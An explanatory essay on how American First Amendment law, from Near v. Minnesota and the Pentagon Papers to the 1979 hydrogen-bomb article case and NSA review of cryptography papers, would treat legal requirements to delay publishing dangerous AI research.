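# Legal limits on requiring delayed publication of dangerous AI research

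## How American courts judge an order to wait

Governments sometimes want researchers to delay publishing a dangerous finding for a few weeks or months, long enough to repair a flaw, warn the people at risk or decide whether the work should come out at all. In artificial intelligence, the work might be a paper, a piece of software or a trained model. A delay rule is any legal requirement to wait for a fixed time, a review or permission before publishing or releasing such work. In the United States, the main limit on delay rules is the First Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts enforce it against Congress, the president, federal agencies and the states.

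Suppose a laboratory has found a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a whole class of AI models. It has written a paper and wants to post it on Monday, and the government wants it to wait. There are several ways to go about that:

- A fixed waiting period. Nobody may publish until, say, 30 days after finishing the work, and no official reads anything in the meantime.
- Notice followed by a wait. The laboratory tells an agency what it plans to publish and may go ahead after a set number of days, unless the agency goes to court first.
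- Review with a deadline. An agency examines the paper and must decide by a certain date.
- A licence with no deadline. The laboratory needs permission, and silence means no.
- A court injunction. The government sues, and a judge orders this laboratory not to publish this paper.
- Staged release. The paper goes at once to a few trusted parties, such as the companies that have to repair their models, and to everyone else later.

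A single statute can mix these forms. How a court treats such a statute depends mostly on whether an official can stop a paper after seeing its contents and whether the rule applies only to certain subjects.

An order to delay publishing technical findings raises a First Amendment question only if those findings are speech. The Supreme Court took a broad view of speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned a Vermont law restricting the sale and use, for drug marketing, of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed. Vermont argued that the records were closer to a commodity than to speech. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six of the nine justices, answered that creating and spreading information is speech, and that much of the speech that advances human knowledge begins with facts. The Court struck down the law. A research paper, which contains a method and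 an argument, has a stronger claim to be speech than prescription data does. But *Sorrell* settles only that the First Amendment applies, since nobody claimed that the records were dangerous. The legal scholar Robert Bork took a narrower view in 1971, arguing that the amendment covers political speech but not scientific expression. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) places his view at the far end of the debate. Mark and Scher, who favour legal limits on dangerous AI, accept that the amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps more weakly. Software and model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a model) are harder to classify.

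### Restraint before publication, punishment after it

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. The modern American rule against prior restraints dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota statute let a county attorney sue to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In 1927 the attorney for Hennepin County used it against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that had accused the police chief and other officials, over nine issues, of tolerating a gangster or working with him. A judge permanently barred the owner, Jay Near, from publishing any paper that fit the statute's description. If Near started again, he risked up to a year in jail for contempt of court unless he could convince a judge that the new paper did not fit it.

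Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this arrangement "of the essence of censorship", largely for historical reasons. England had once licensed its printers, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as freedom from that kind of advance control, meaning that a publisher could print what he liked and take the consequences. Hughes agreed with later critics that press freedom must include more than this, but he treated protection from advance control as its chief purpose. In an ordinary libel case, the public has read the article by the time a court weighs it, whereas the Minnesota publisher had to persuade a judge before readers could see anything.

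Hughes allowed exceptions. A government may stop obscene publications and incitement to violence, and in wartime it may stop people from obstructing recruitment or printing the sailing dates of troopships and the location of troops. The troopship example matters most for dangerous research. A sailing date needs to stay secret only until the ship has docked, so a temporary ban would protect it completely.

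### The Pentagon Papers and the standard of proof

Forty years later the federal government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing material from a classified history of American involvement in Vietnam, as Kobrick (2019) recounts in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*. A former Defense Department official had leaked the 47-volume history, and the *New York Times* began publishing material from it on 13 June 1971. The government sued the next day, and on 15 June Judge Murray Gurfein ordered the paper to stop while he considered the case. The *Washington Post* started its own series on 18 June. Judge Gerhard Gesell refused to restrain the *Post*, but an appeals court overruled him 2 to 1. Both trial judges then heard the government's witnesses, and neither thought the evidence justified a longer ban. The case reached the Supreme Court within days, and on 30 June the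 justices ruled 6 to 3 for the newspapers. By then the *Times* had been under restraint for 15 days.

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held in a short unsigned opinion that a prior restraint comes to it "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome that presumption. Each of the nine justices also wrote separately, and the standard that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion. Stewart believed that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

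The wording of Stewart's sentence narrows what the government can stop. If a paper might let a skilled attacker do terrible harm after another six months of work, the damage would probably be neither direct nor immediate in Stewart's sense, and "surely" rules out a case built on probabilities. Mark and Scher attribute the standard to the Court as a whole, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion, so it binds lower courts less firmly than its fame suggests.

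The separate opinions of 1971 also leave open whether a delay rule for AI research would be constitutional if Congress wrote it with care. The government had no statute authorising an injunction and relied mainly on the president's own powers over defence and foreign affairs. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunction against the press whatever Congress did, and Justice William Brennan would have allowed almost none. The other three votes in the majority were more conditional. White rejected the injunction "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Stewart wrote that if Congress did pass a specific law for such cases, courts would have to rule on whether it was constitutional. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in Kobrick's account, rested his opinion on the missing statute.

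White also warned publishers that the government could still prosecute the newspapers under the espionage laws after failing to get an injunction, and he thought such a prosecution might succeed.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) provides a more usable set of questions. Erwin Simants was accused of murdering six people in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 according to MTSU's online encyclopedia entry *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart (1976)*. The trial judge feared that news coverage would make a fair jury impossible, so he barred the press from reporting confessions and other strongly incriminating facts until the jury was in place. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who had sided with the government in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote the opinion striking the order down. He began by asking whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability,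 justified the restriction on speech, a formula that another encyclopedia entry, *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart 427 U.S. 539 (1976)*, traces to a 1951 decision. He then worked through three questions.

Burger first asked how much harm publication would do and how likely that harm was. He thought the coverage might well have affected the trial, but that its effect on jurors not yet chosen was speculative. Next he asked whether milder measures would be enough. The trial judge could have moved or postponed the trial, or questioned the jurors closely, and had not found that such steps would fail. Last, Burger asked whether the order would work. People in such a small town would talk, and rumour could do more damage than accurate reporting.

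These questions apply fairly easily to research. The milder measures might be a request to the laboratory or an early warning to the affected companies. The order is less likely to work if copies are already circulating or other groups are close to the same result. White raised the problem of existing copies in 1971, when he doubted that an injunction could prevent the harm because so many people already had the Vietnam study.

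### Bans that end on their own

American judges have mostly rejected the argument, which a lawyer defending a 30-day hold would make, that a delay silences nobody because the paper eventually comes out. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Nebraska order even though it was temporary. Chief Justice Burger wrote, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart*, that the threat of later punishment "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it "at least for the time". Timing is part of what a publisher controls. Justice Douglas pointed out in 1971 that the country was debating Vietnam and that the Pentagon Papers bore directly on that debate. Similarly, a safety finding is much less useful if it appears the week after a vote on an AI bill.

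Brennan took the argument furthest. He wrote that the government could not obtain even an "interim restraining order" without proof that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to the loss of a troopship at sea. In his view, the orders of June 1971 violated the First Amendment even though they were meant to give judges time to examine the government's claim.

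Other judges were more willing to allow a short delay, and their position has some force. Gurfein reasoned that a brief halt would harm the *Times* less than a disastrous disclosure would harm the country. The appeals court in Washington wanted to keep things as they were until a court had heard the evidence, because a disclosure cannot be undone. The Supreme Court left the newspapers under temporary orders from 25 June until it ruled. Burger complained in dissent that the *Times* had held the study for three months before publishing, while the courts had only days. No majority has ever held that every short interim order is void, so a judge could probably still block publication of an AI paper for a few days if it seemed dangerous.

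If a temporary ban is sometimes permissible, whether a particular ban is lawful depends largely on its length and procedure. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland*, 380 U.S. 51 (1965), which concerned film censorship. Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing one without a licence. In a unanimous decision written by Justice Brennan, the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set limits on any such system. Lawyers call these limits the Freedman safeguards.

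The censor must, within a short period fixed in advance, either grant the licence or go to court to stop the showing. Until a judge rules, any ban may only preserve the existing state of affairs, and only for what the U.S. Supreme Court called "the shortest period compatible with sound judicial procedure". The judge must reach a final decision promptly. The censor carries the burden of proof, so the speaker wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Maryland's system met none of these requirements. The Supreme Court explained that an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to start the lawsuit himself and persuade the court that the First Amendment protected the film. The ban continued however long the case took, and the statute did not assure him of a quick ruling.

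Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied the safeguards to Chicago's film ordinance, which allowed 50 to 57 days for administrative review and did not provide for a prompt court decision afterwards. The Court held that the ordinance violated the exhibitors' rights. Many proposals for reviewing AI research or models would need at least that much time. The ruling does not establish that 50 days is always too long, because the ordinance also lacked a deadline for the courts, but it offers little support for an agency that wants two months.

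There is another reason to doubt that the *Freedman* safeguards can save a delay rule for research. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan, who wrote *Freedman*, said that decision was beside the point. Obscenity lies outside the First Amendment, so a film censor has to sort protected speech from unprotected speech, and a short pause for sorting may be tolerable. Everyone agreed that the First Amendment protected the Vietnam study, so there was nothing to sort. The same is true of a research paper. However, the Court has since required *Freedman*-style deadlines in licensing systems for fully protected speech, such as the one for professional fundraisers in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for the release of AI models if it has clear criteria, quick decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government, but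 they expect a secrecy order against research to face Stewart's much stricter standard.

### Rules that pick out a subject

A judge will also ask whether the rule depends on what the paper is about. A rule is content-based if it applies because of the subject or message of speech, and content-neutral if the government can both apply and justify it without regard to what anyone says. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on broadcasting any such announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. A 30-day hold on papers about defeating AI model safeguards would be content-based. A 30-day hold on every software release, including word processors, looks content-neutral, although courts have a body of case law on telling the two apart.

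Most content-based rules must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest order, and to pursue it by the least restrictive means. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, under which an important interest is enough, provided the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Content-neutral permit systems also do not need the Freedman safeguards. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, distinguishes viewpoint-based rules, which favour one side of an argument, and treats the prohibition on them as the most important principle when governments restrict AI. A rule that delayed papers concluding that a model is unsafe, but not papers calling it safe, would be viewpoint-based.

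Most delay rules aimed at dangerous findings will be content-based, because the danger lies in what the paper teaches. Such rules are hard to defend, though some laws do survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on "material support" for designated terrorist groups, even as applied to people who wanted to train them in peaceful dispute resolution. Mark and Scher stress that the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent, and they infer that a compelling interest can rest on future harms that would never meet Stewart's standard. The inference is reasonable, but *Holder* is a weaker precedent for delay than they suggest. The criminal statute in that case covered help coordinated with listed groups and left everyone free to publish independently, a freedom that a delay rule removes for as long as it lasts.

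Governments can also argue for the easier standard by saying that they are regulating conduct. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and a court convicted him under a law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) and set out a test for rules on conduct that also expresses something. The rule must be within the government's constitutional power and further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the incidental limit on speech must be no greater than that interest requires. O'Brien lost because the government wanted the cards intact to run the draft, regardless of what their owners thought about the war.

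An agency could try the same argument by describing the release of a paper or model as an export or the operation of a hazardous product. For a paper, the argument will usually fail on the third condition. In *Holder*, the government asked for the *O'Brien* test, and the justices refused because the conduct that broke the law there consisted of communicating a message. Posting a paper on how to strip a model's safeguards also communicates a message, and the government would want to delay it because of what readers would learn.

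## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. He believed his order was the first of its kind in the country's history. The case resembles a dispute over AI research more closely than the Pentagon Papers case does, because the author had worked out the design himself, without leaked government documents.

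Howard Morland was a 36-year-old peace activist who had flown cargo planes for the Air Force and taken a few college courses in physics and chemistry. He wrote the article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, to show that official secrecy about the bomb served no public purpose. In the magazine's reprint of the article, Knoll, Morland and colleagues describe six months of research. Morland read books, recruitment brochures and environmental impact statements, toured weapons plants and interviewed scientists and engineers. Some of his sources were not public. A student who knew workers at a weapons plant gave him a useful hint, and people familiar with the weapons programme, who could not discuss it openly, confirmed his account.

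On 27 February the managing editor sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), officials decided that a significant portion of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and on 7 March its lawyer told the department that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day. On 9 March Warren heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order. He meant it to last about a week, but it ran for 17 days because both sides asked for more time to file evidence.

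### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists rather than officials. Mark and Scher recount that scientists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper reported that carbon would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, so they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. After the war, Congress made secrecy compulsory through the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954.

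The Act's central term, "restricted data", covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition applies no matter who produced the information. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because even a physicist's own calculation about weapon design is restricted as soon as she writes it down, whereas an ordinary government document becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be.

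Two other clauses make the definition enforceable. One forbids anyone to disclose restricted data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The other lets the government ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break the Act.

### Judge Warren's reasoning

Warren called the statute the "most vital difference" between his case and the one in 1971. He held that its ban on communicating or disclosing restricted data covered printing the data in a magazine, and that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad as applied to Morland's article. The statute meets part of Justice White's objection in 1971 that the government lacked "express and appropriately limited" authority from Congress. It gave express authority, but that authority is harder to call limited, because "all data" about weapon design covers a student's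 essay as well as a blueprint, and only the "reason to believe" condition narrows it. Warren also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without any statute because the likely harm was so grave.

Another distinction he drew is weak. He said the government had offered no strong reason in 1971 for suppressing the Vietnam study beyond possible embarrassment, but even Justice Stewart, who voted for the newspapers, thought some of the documents should stay secret.

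Warren worried that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, since the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." About 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the weapon. He recalled that French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction in the late 1930s had overlooked a seemingly elementary point, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He reasoned that even if other countries would eventually get the bomb, how long they took could matter a great deal.

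That is a serious argument for delay, but it does not meet Stewart's standard. Warren left out the word "surely" when he restated the test, and his conclusions of law refer to a "likelihood" of injury. It is also not obvious that the damage would have been immediate, since a foreign government would have needed years of work to use the article. Warren avoided this problem by treating other countries' faster progress as the injury. By that reasoning, almost any useful paper on a dangerous technology would cause immediate harm.

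Warren had a stronger case for calling the harm irreparable, since nobody can recall a published design. He compared publishing the design to publishing troop movements in wartime, the exception from *Near v. Minnesota*, but a bomb design, unlike a sailing date, remains useful for decades. The injunction was to last until the court finally decided the case, and his reasoning implied no time when publication would become safe.

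The government wanted only certain passages removed, and Warren saw "no plausible reason" why citizens needed to know how to build the bomb to argue about it. Morland answered that secrecy about technical matters was his subject. His article said that Congressman Ronald Dellums had asked the Department of Energy why it expected a shortage of plutonium. The department replied that it could not answer most of his questions publicly, and that the list of questions should itself be classified.

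Warren's distinction has some appeal, because a writer can criticize secrecy without printing a weapon design. But Stewart's test does not depend on whether readers need the information, and a judge who decides how much detail a debate requires is doing an editor's job. The distinction is also of little help to scientists, whose contribution may consist entirely of technical detail.

Finally, Warren compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk" and thought it favoured the government. But he did not apply the discount for improbability from *Nebraska Press*, and he never estimated how much more likely a nuclear war would become if Morland's article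 appeared. If a judge ignores probability, a sufficiently terrible outcome will justify a ban however remote it is, and the heavy presumption against prior restraints has no effect.

Warren also had to rely on experts who disagreed. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose published article on the bomb was a source for the defence, swore for the government that the manuscript's design concepts were not in the public literature. Affidavit fragments in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive* include the opposite opinion, that Morland's article appeared to contain nothing beyond what follows from well-known physical principles. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided it would only add more opinions. One of his main findings, that the article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than any previous publication, closely follows an affidavit's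 wording.

### Six months of silence

The Federation of American Scientists urged the parties to settle out of court and warned that similar conflicts would arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren proposed mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a respected lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearance. The panel would discuss the disputed passages with both sides and report back in ten days. The magazine's editors declined, saying that the Founders had not written mediation into the Bill of Rights. Warren then issued the injunction on 26 March, barring the magazine from publishing any restricted data in the article.

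The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already out. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports on hydrogen weapons, which had then stood for several years on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the three concepts that the government had described as the essential secret. Warren still kept the injunction in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 15 June. He held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read them. He also found recent newspaper and magazine articles too speculative and general to help the defence.

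This second ruling is harder to defend than the first. Warren relied on a 1975 appeals court decision that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, because readers trust an official source more than a rumour. But the Los Alamos reports were official documents. He also said there was "no showing" that the injunction had become ineffective, although the government had the burden of justifying the restraint.

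The appeals court scheduled argument for 10 September, more than five months after the injunction. By comparison, the courts had finished the Pentagon Papers case in 15 days. The magazine asked the Supreme Court to order an earlier hearing, but the Court refused on 2 July in *Morland v. Sprecher*. It said the magazine had given up any right to a faster appeal by proposing a slow timetable, taking 81 days to file its opening brief and asking for speed only in mid-June. A dissenting justice thought the delay was still excessive.

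The government abandoned the case before the appeals court ruled. In September the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter containing similar technical material, and Mark and Scher link the government's decision to that publication. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit lifted the injunction on 28 September at the government's request. Its published entry, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), contains little more than the word "dismissed". The magazine ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

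Knoll and colleagues believed that the government had dropped the case to avoid losing. They also noted that the lawsuit had revealed far more technical information than the article contained, and that the article turned out to have some errors. Even so, the courts had kept the article out of print for six months and nineteen days, longer than many proposals for reviewing AI research would delay a paper.

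### Do recipes for harm deserve less protection?

Warren treated Morland's article as one of the rare exceptions that *Near* allowed for wartime secrets. Some lawyers argue more broadly that speech deserves less protection whenever it teaches people how to do serious harm. The best-known support for this argument is *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a case about *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing. A hired killer had followed the book's instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland, and the victims' families sued the publisher. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit. The court said a jury could find that the book's only real use was to help murderers.

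The decision only weakly supports delaying research. To get an early ruling on the constitutional question, the publisher had agreed to let the court assume that it intended to help criminals. Few researchers have that intent. The families were also seeking damages after publication, and nobody asked the court to block the book's publication.

*Crime-Facilitating Speech* (Volokh, 2005) gives the fullest treatment of how far the First Amendment protects instructions that help people commit crimes. The Supreme Court had never decided the question, and lower courts had reached conflicting results. Volokh points out that such information usually has lawful uses too. For example, a description of a flaw in an operating system can help both intruders and the engineers trying to keep them out. He would therefore protect most of it, even if doing so slightly raised the risk of murder. He would allow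 restrictions on information given to people whom the speaker knows to be criminals, and on information with almost no lawful use.

He would also allow them for information that could contribute to extraordinary harm, which he defines as something like tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. His examples are nuclear and biological weapons. He thinks the probability of such harm is too hard to estimate, so he would tentatively let the government restrict instructions for making these weapons without asking courts to guess it. This fixes one weakness in Warren's reasoning by replacing an open-ended comparison of risks with a high threshold. But courts would no longer ask how likely the harm is, and that question would protect a great deal of harmless research. Volokh admits that his exception could confine whole fields to people working with government permission, and that secrecy might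 hurt the development of defences more than it hurts attackers. The law professor Steven Gey, in a passage quoted on Volokh's blog, objected that the remaining protection would depend on how narrowly courts read the exceptions. Volokh himself doubts that Morland's article was dangerous enough to qualify, because any country with the industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably had scientists who could work out the design.

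The Supreme Court created a larger obstacle in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), when it struck down a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The government had argued that courts should decide whether a category of speech is protected by weighing its value against its harm to society. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight of the nine justices, called this idea "startling and dangerous". He wrote that the recognised exceptions, such as obscenity and incitement, are based on history, and that courts have no "freewheeling authority" to add to them. The Court kept to this approach in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Mark and Scher note that four justices in that case rejected the government's claim that false statements receive no First Amendment protection.

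A new exception for dangerous knowledge, justified mainly by the scale of the harm, looks much like the weighing that *Stevens* rejected. The Court did leave room for categories of speech that have long been unprotected but never named, so a government lawyer could look for an old tradition of suppressing technical secrets. The lawyer could also invoke the exception for speech integral to a crime, which the Supreme Court has revived since 2006, as the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* describes. That exception covers a person who gives bomb instructions to a known terrorist, but it would cover a paper posted for everyone only if a statute first made the posting a crime, and then the argument would be circular.

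An essay excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that courts should require a serious social harm before they allow punishment for any speech crime, whatever the prosecutor calls it. *Stevens* does not settle every case about dangerous research, because a government can accept that a paper has full protection and still try to satisfy strict scrutiny or, as the government did in 1979, rely on *Near*'s exception for military secrets.

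### What the ruling is worth for AI

The *Progressive* ruling carries little weight as a precedent. A single trial judge made it at a preliminary stage, no higher court reviewed its merits, and the injunction no longer exists. One federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges even in the same district, so Mark and Scher are too generous in describing the ruling as not binding outside the original court's jurisdiction. The ruling remains the only decision to address the born-secret rule directly. Prosecutors have rarely tested the rule since, partly because a trial could reveal more secrets.

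The ruling is more useful as evidence of how a judge may rule when cabinet officers swear that an article could lead to catastrophe. Warren took the First Amendment seriously and admitted that he might be wrong, but still issued the injunction. Volokh expects other judges to do the same in extreme cases.

The government had some advantages in 1979 that it would lack in a case about AI research. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, although Mark and Scher see the Act as a model for classifying research. Such a law would be hard to draft because weapon design is a fairly small and well-defined subject, whereas "all data" on the design of AI models would cover much of modern computer science. The government could also point to Hiroshima as proof of what nuclear weapons do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction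 and that a restraint would need hard evidence. A court would have to judge the evidence available on the day of the hearing.

In other respects an AI case could be stronger. Morland's readers needed a government's resources to act on what he wrote, but anyone with a computer might within hours use a working method for removing a model's safeguards, which comes much closer to immediate harm. If the developers could repair their models within a few weeks, the method would need to stay secret only until then, like the sailing date of a troopship, so a judge could order a short delay instead of an indefinite ban.

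It is less clear that such an order would work. In 1979 only a few governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, but an injunction against one magazine did not keep the secret for even a year. Many companies and universities in several countries are working on the same AI problems, and an American court can bind only those within its jurisdiction.

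## Cryptography papers and export licences, 1977 to 2000

Cryptography is the science of secret writing. Governments and their armed forces did most of the serious work on it until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish powerful methods. Over the next 25 years, American officials tried to slow the spread of those methods with secrecy orders, voluntary review and export licences. Cryptography is more like AI research than nuclear weapons are, because the work consisted of ordinary papers and programs with a large commercial market, and readers needed only a computer to use it.

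The officials most concerned about open publication worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, they feared that foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, notice that their existing codes were weak, or learn something that helped them read American messages. Code machines also stay in service for a long time. In 1982 some of the equipment in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on devices meant to last until 2030. Delaying a paper by 30 days would do little to protect such machines.

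### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium that included several important papers on encryption. Before it took place, a member named Joseph Meyer warned in a letter that the presentations could expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The US government treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the warning concerned a talk by Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, on work related to public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

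The institute went ahead, and the government took no action. Admiral B. R. Inman, then director of the NSA, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Meyer's letter had no legal force, but it led faculty advisers to present some of the graduate students' papers, to make sure that the universities would back the speakers legally.

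The secrecy orders that followed did have legal force. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, an associate professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. Wallerstein notes that the office gave no reasons, did not say how long the order would last and mentioned no way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases drew protests and wide press coverage. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler that October.

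Both orders rested on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office show new applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it every year without limit. A wartime order lasts until a year after hostilities end. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

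An inventor who breaks an order risks the fine and prison term that Davida's letter described, and may lose any right to the patent. An inventor who obeys can claim compensation from the agency for the damage that secrecy causes and for any government use of the invention, provided the patent would otherwise have been granted. If the agency refuses or offers too little, the inventor can sue. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them older orders that agencies had renewed.

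The Act does not restrict research papers in themselves, because an order applies to a patent application. It therefore does not cover a researcher who publishes a method and never seeks a patent, though the born-secret rule would if the method concerned nuclear weapons. But once an order exists, it covers disclosure of the invention in any form, so Davida could not have avoided it by giving a lecture.

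This makes the Act a poor tool for delaying AI research. A laboratory that posts its method online before applying for a patent gives the government no chance to object. It is also uncertain whether the Act is constitutional. The government can argue that an inventor who asks for a patent, which is a legal monopoly, accepts some control in return. But an agency can renew an order indefinitely without persuading a judge, which would fail the Freedman safeguards if a court applied them.

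### The Justice Department's opinion of 1978

While Davida was still under his order, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that licensing cryptographic publications was unconstitutional. The State Department enforced the arms-export law through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, received the office's memorandum, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, on 11 May 1978. The memorandum found that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas and information, and that it lacked meaningful safeguards.

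A later memorandum from the U.S. Department of Justice explains that by "public" cryptography the lawyers meant ideas that scientists and mathematicians in the private sector had developed without government supervision or support. Their conclusion therefore did not cover classified work or research that the government had paid for. The lawyers objected partly because the licensing system lacked safeguards, so their conclusion also left room for a better-designed one.

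Three years later the State Department proposed a narrower rule on technical data, and the Office of Legal Counsel considered the problem again in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. The office accepted that the government could require a licence from an exporter who had arranged to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology, but it still thought the revised rule could apply to some speech unconstitutionally. The distinction between helping a particular foreign customer and publishing for everyone resembles the one the Supreme Court later drew in *Holder*.

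The 1978 opinion is good evidence that a research licence without safeguards is hard to defend, because government lawyers reached that conclusion. But it was not a court judgment, and researchers could not enforce it. The licensing rules still caused trouble for academics in the 1990s.

### Review by invitation

The NSA also tried to see sensitive research earlier by working with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of it. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped to invent a leading public-key system. The NSA believed that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men contact it about funding. The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and withhold them for up to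 60 days while officials reviewed them.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to outside experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the foundation agreed to different terms.

The Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980 with NSF money, devised a broader arrangement. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected this partly because its members, who had not sought security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with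 a voluntary system.

In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return each manuscript promptly, with any requests for changes, deletions or a delay, and explain its reasons "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore both the NSA's requests and the committee's opinion.

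Davida was the only member of the group to reject the plan. In a minority report, he argued against any restraints. He thought it would be difficult to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report to support government controls. His concern was reasonable, since the group had accepted the need for national security limits as a working assumption without seeing the evidence.

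By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the arrangement. It raised national security concerns about only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those concerns were resolved. But the agency disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published before it could object. The results show that researchers would cooperate when the agency asked for little, but not what would have happened if it had wanted to stop an important paper and the author had refused.

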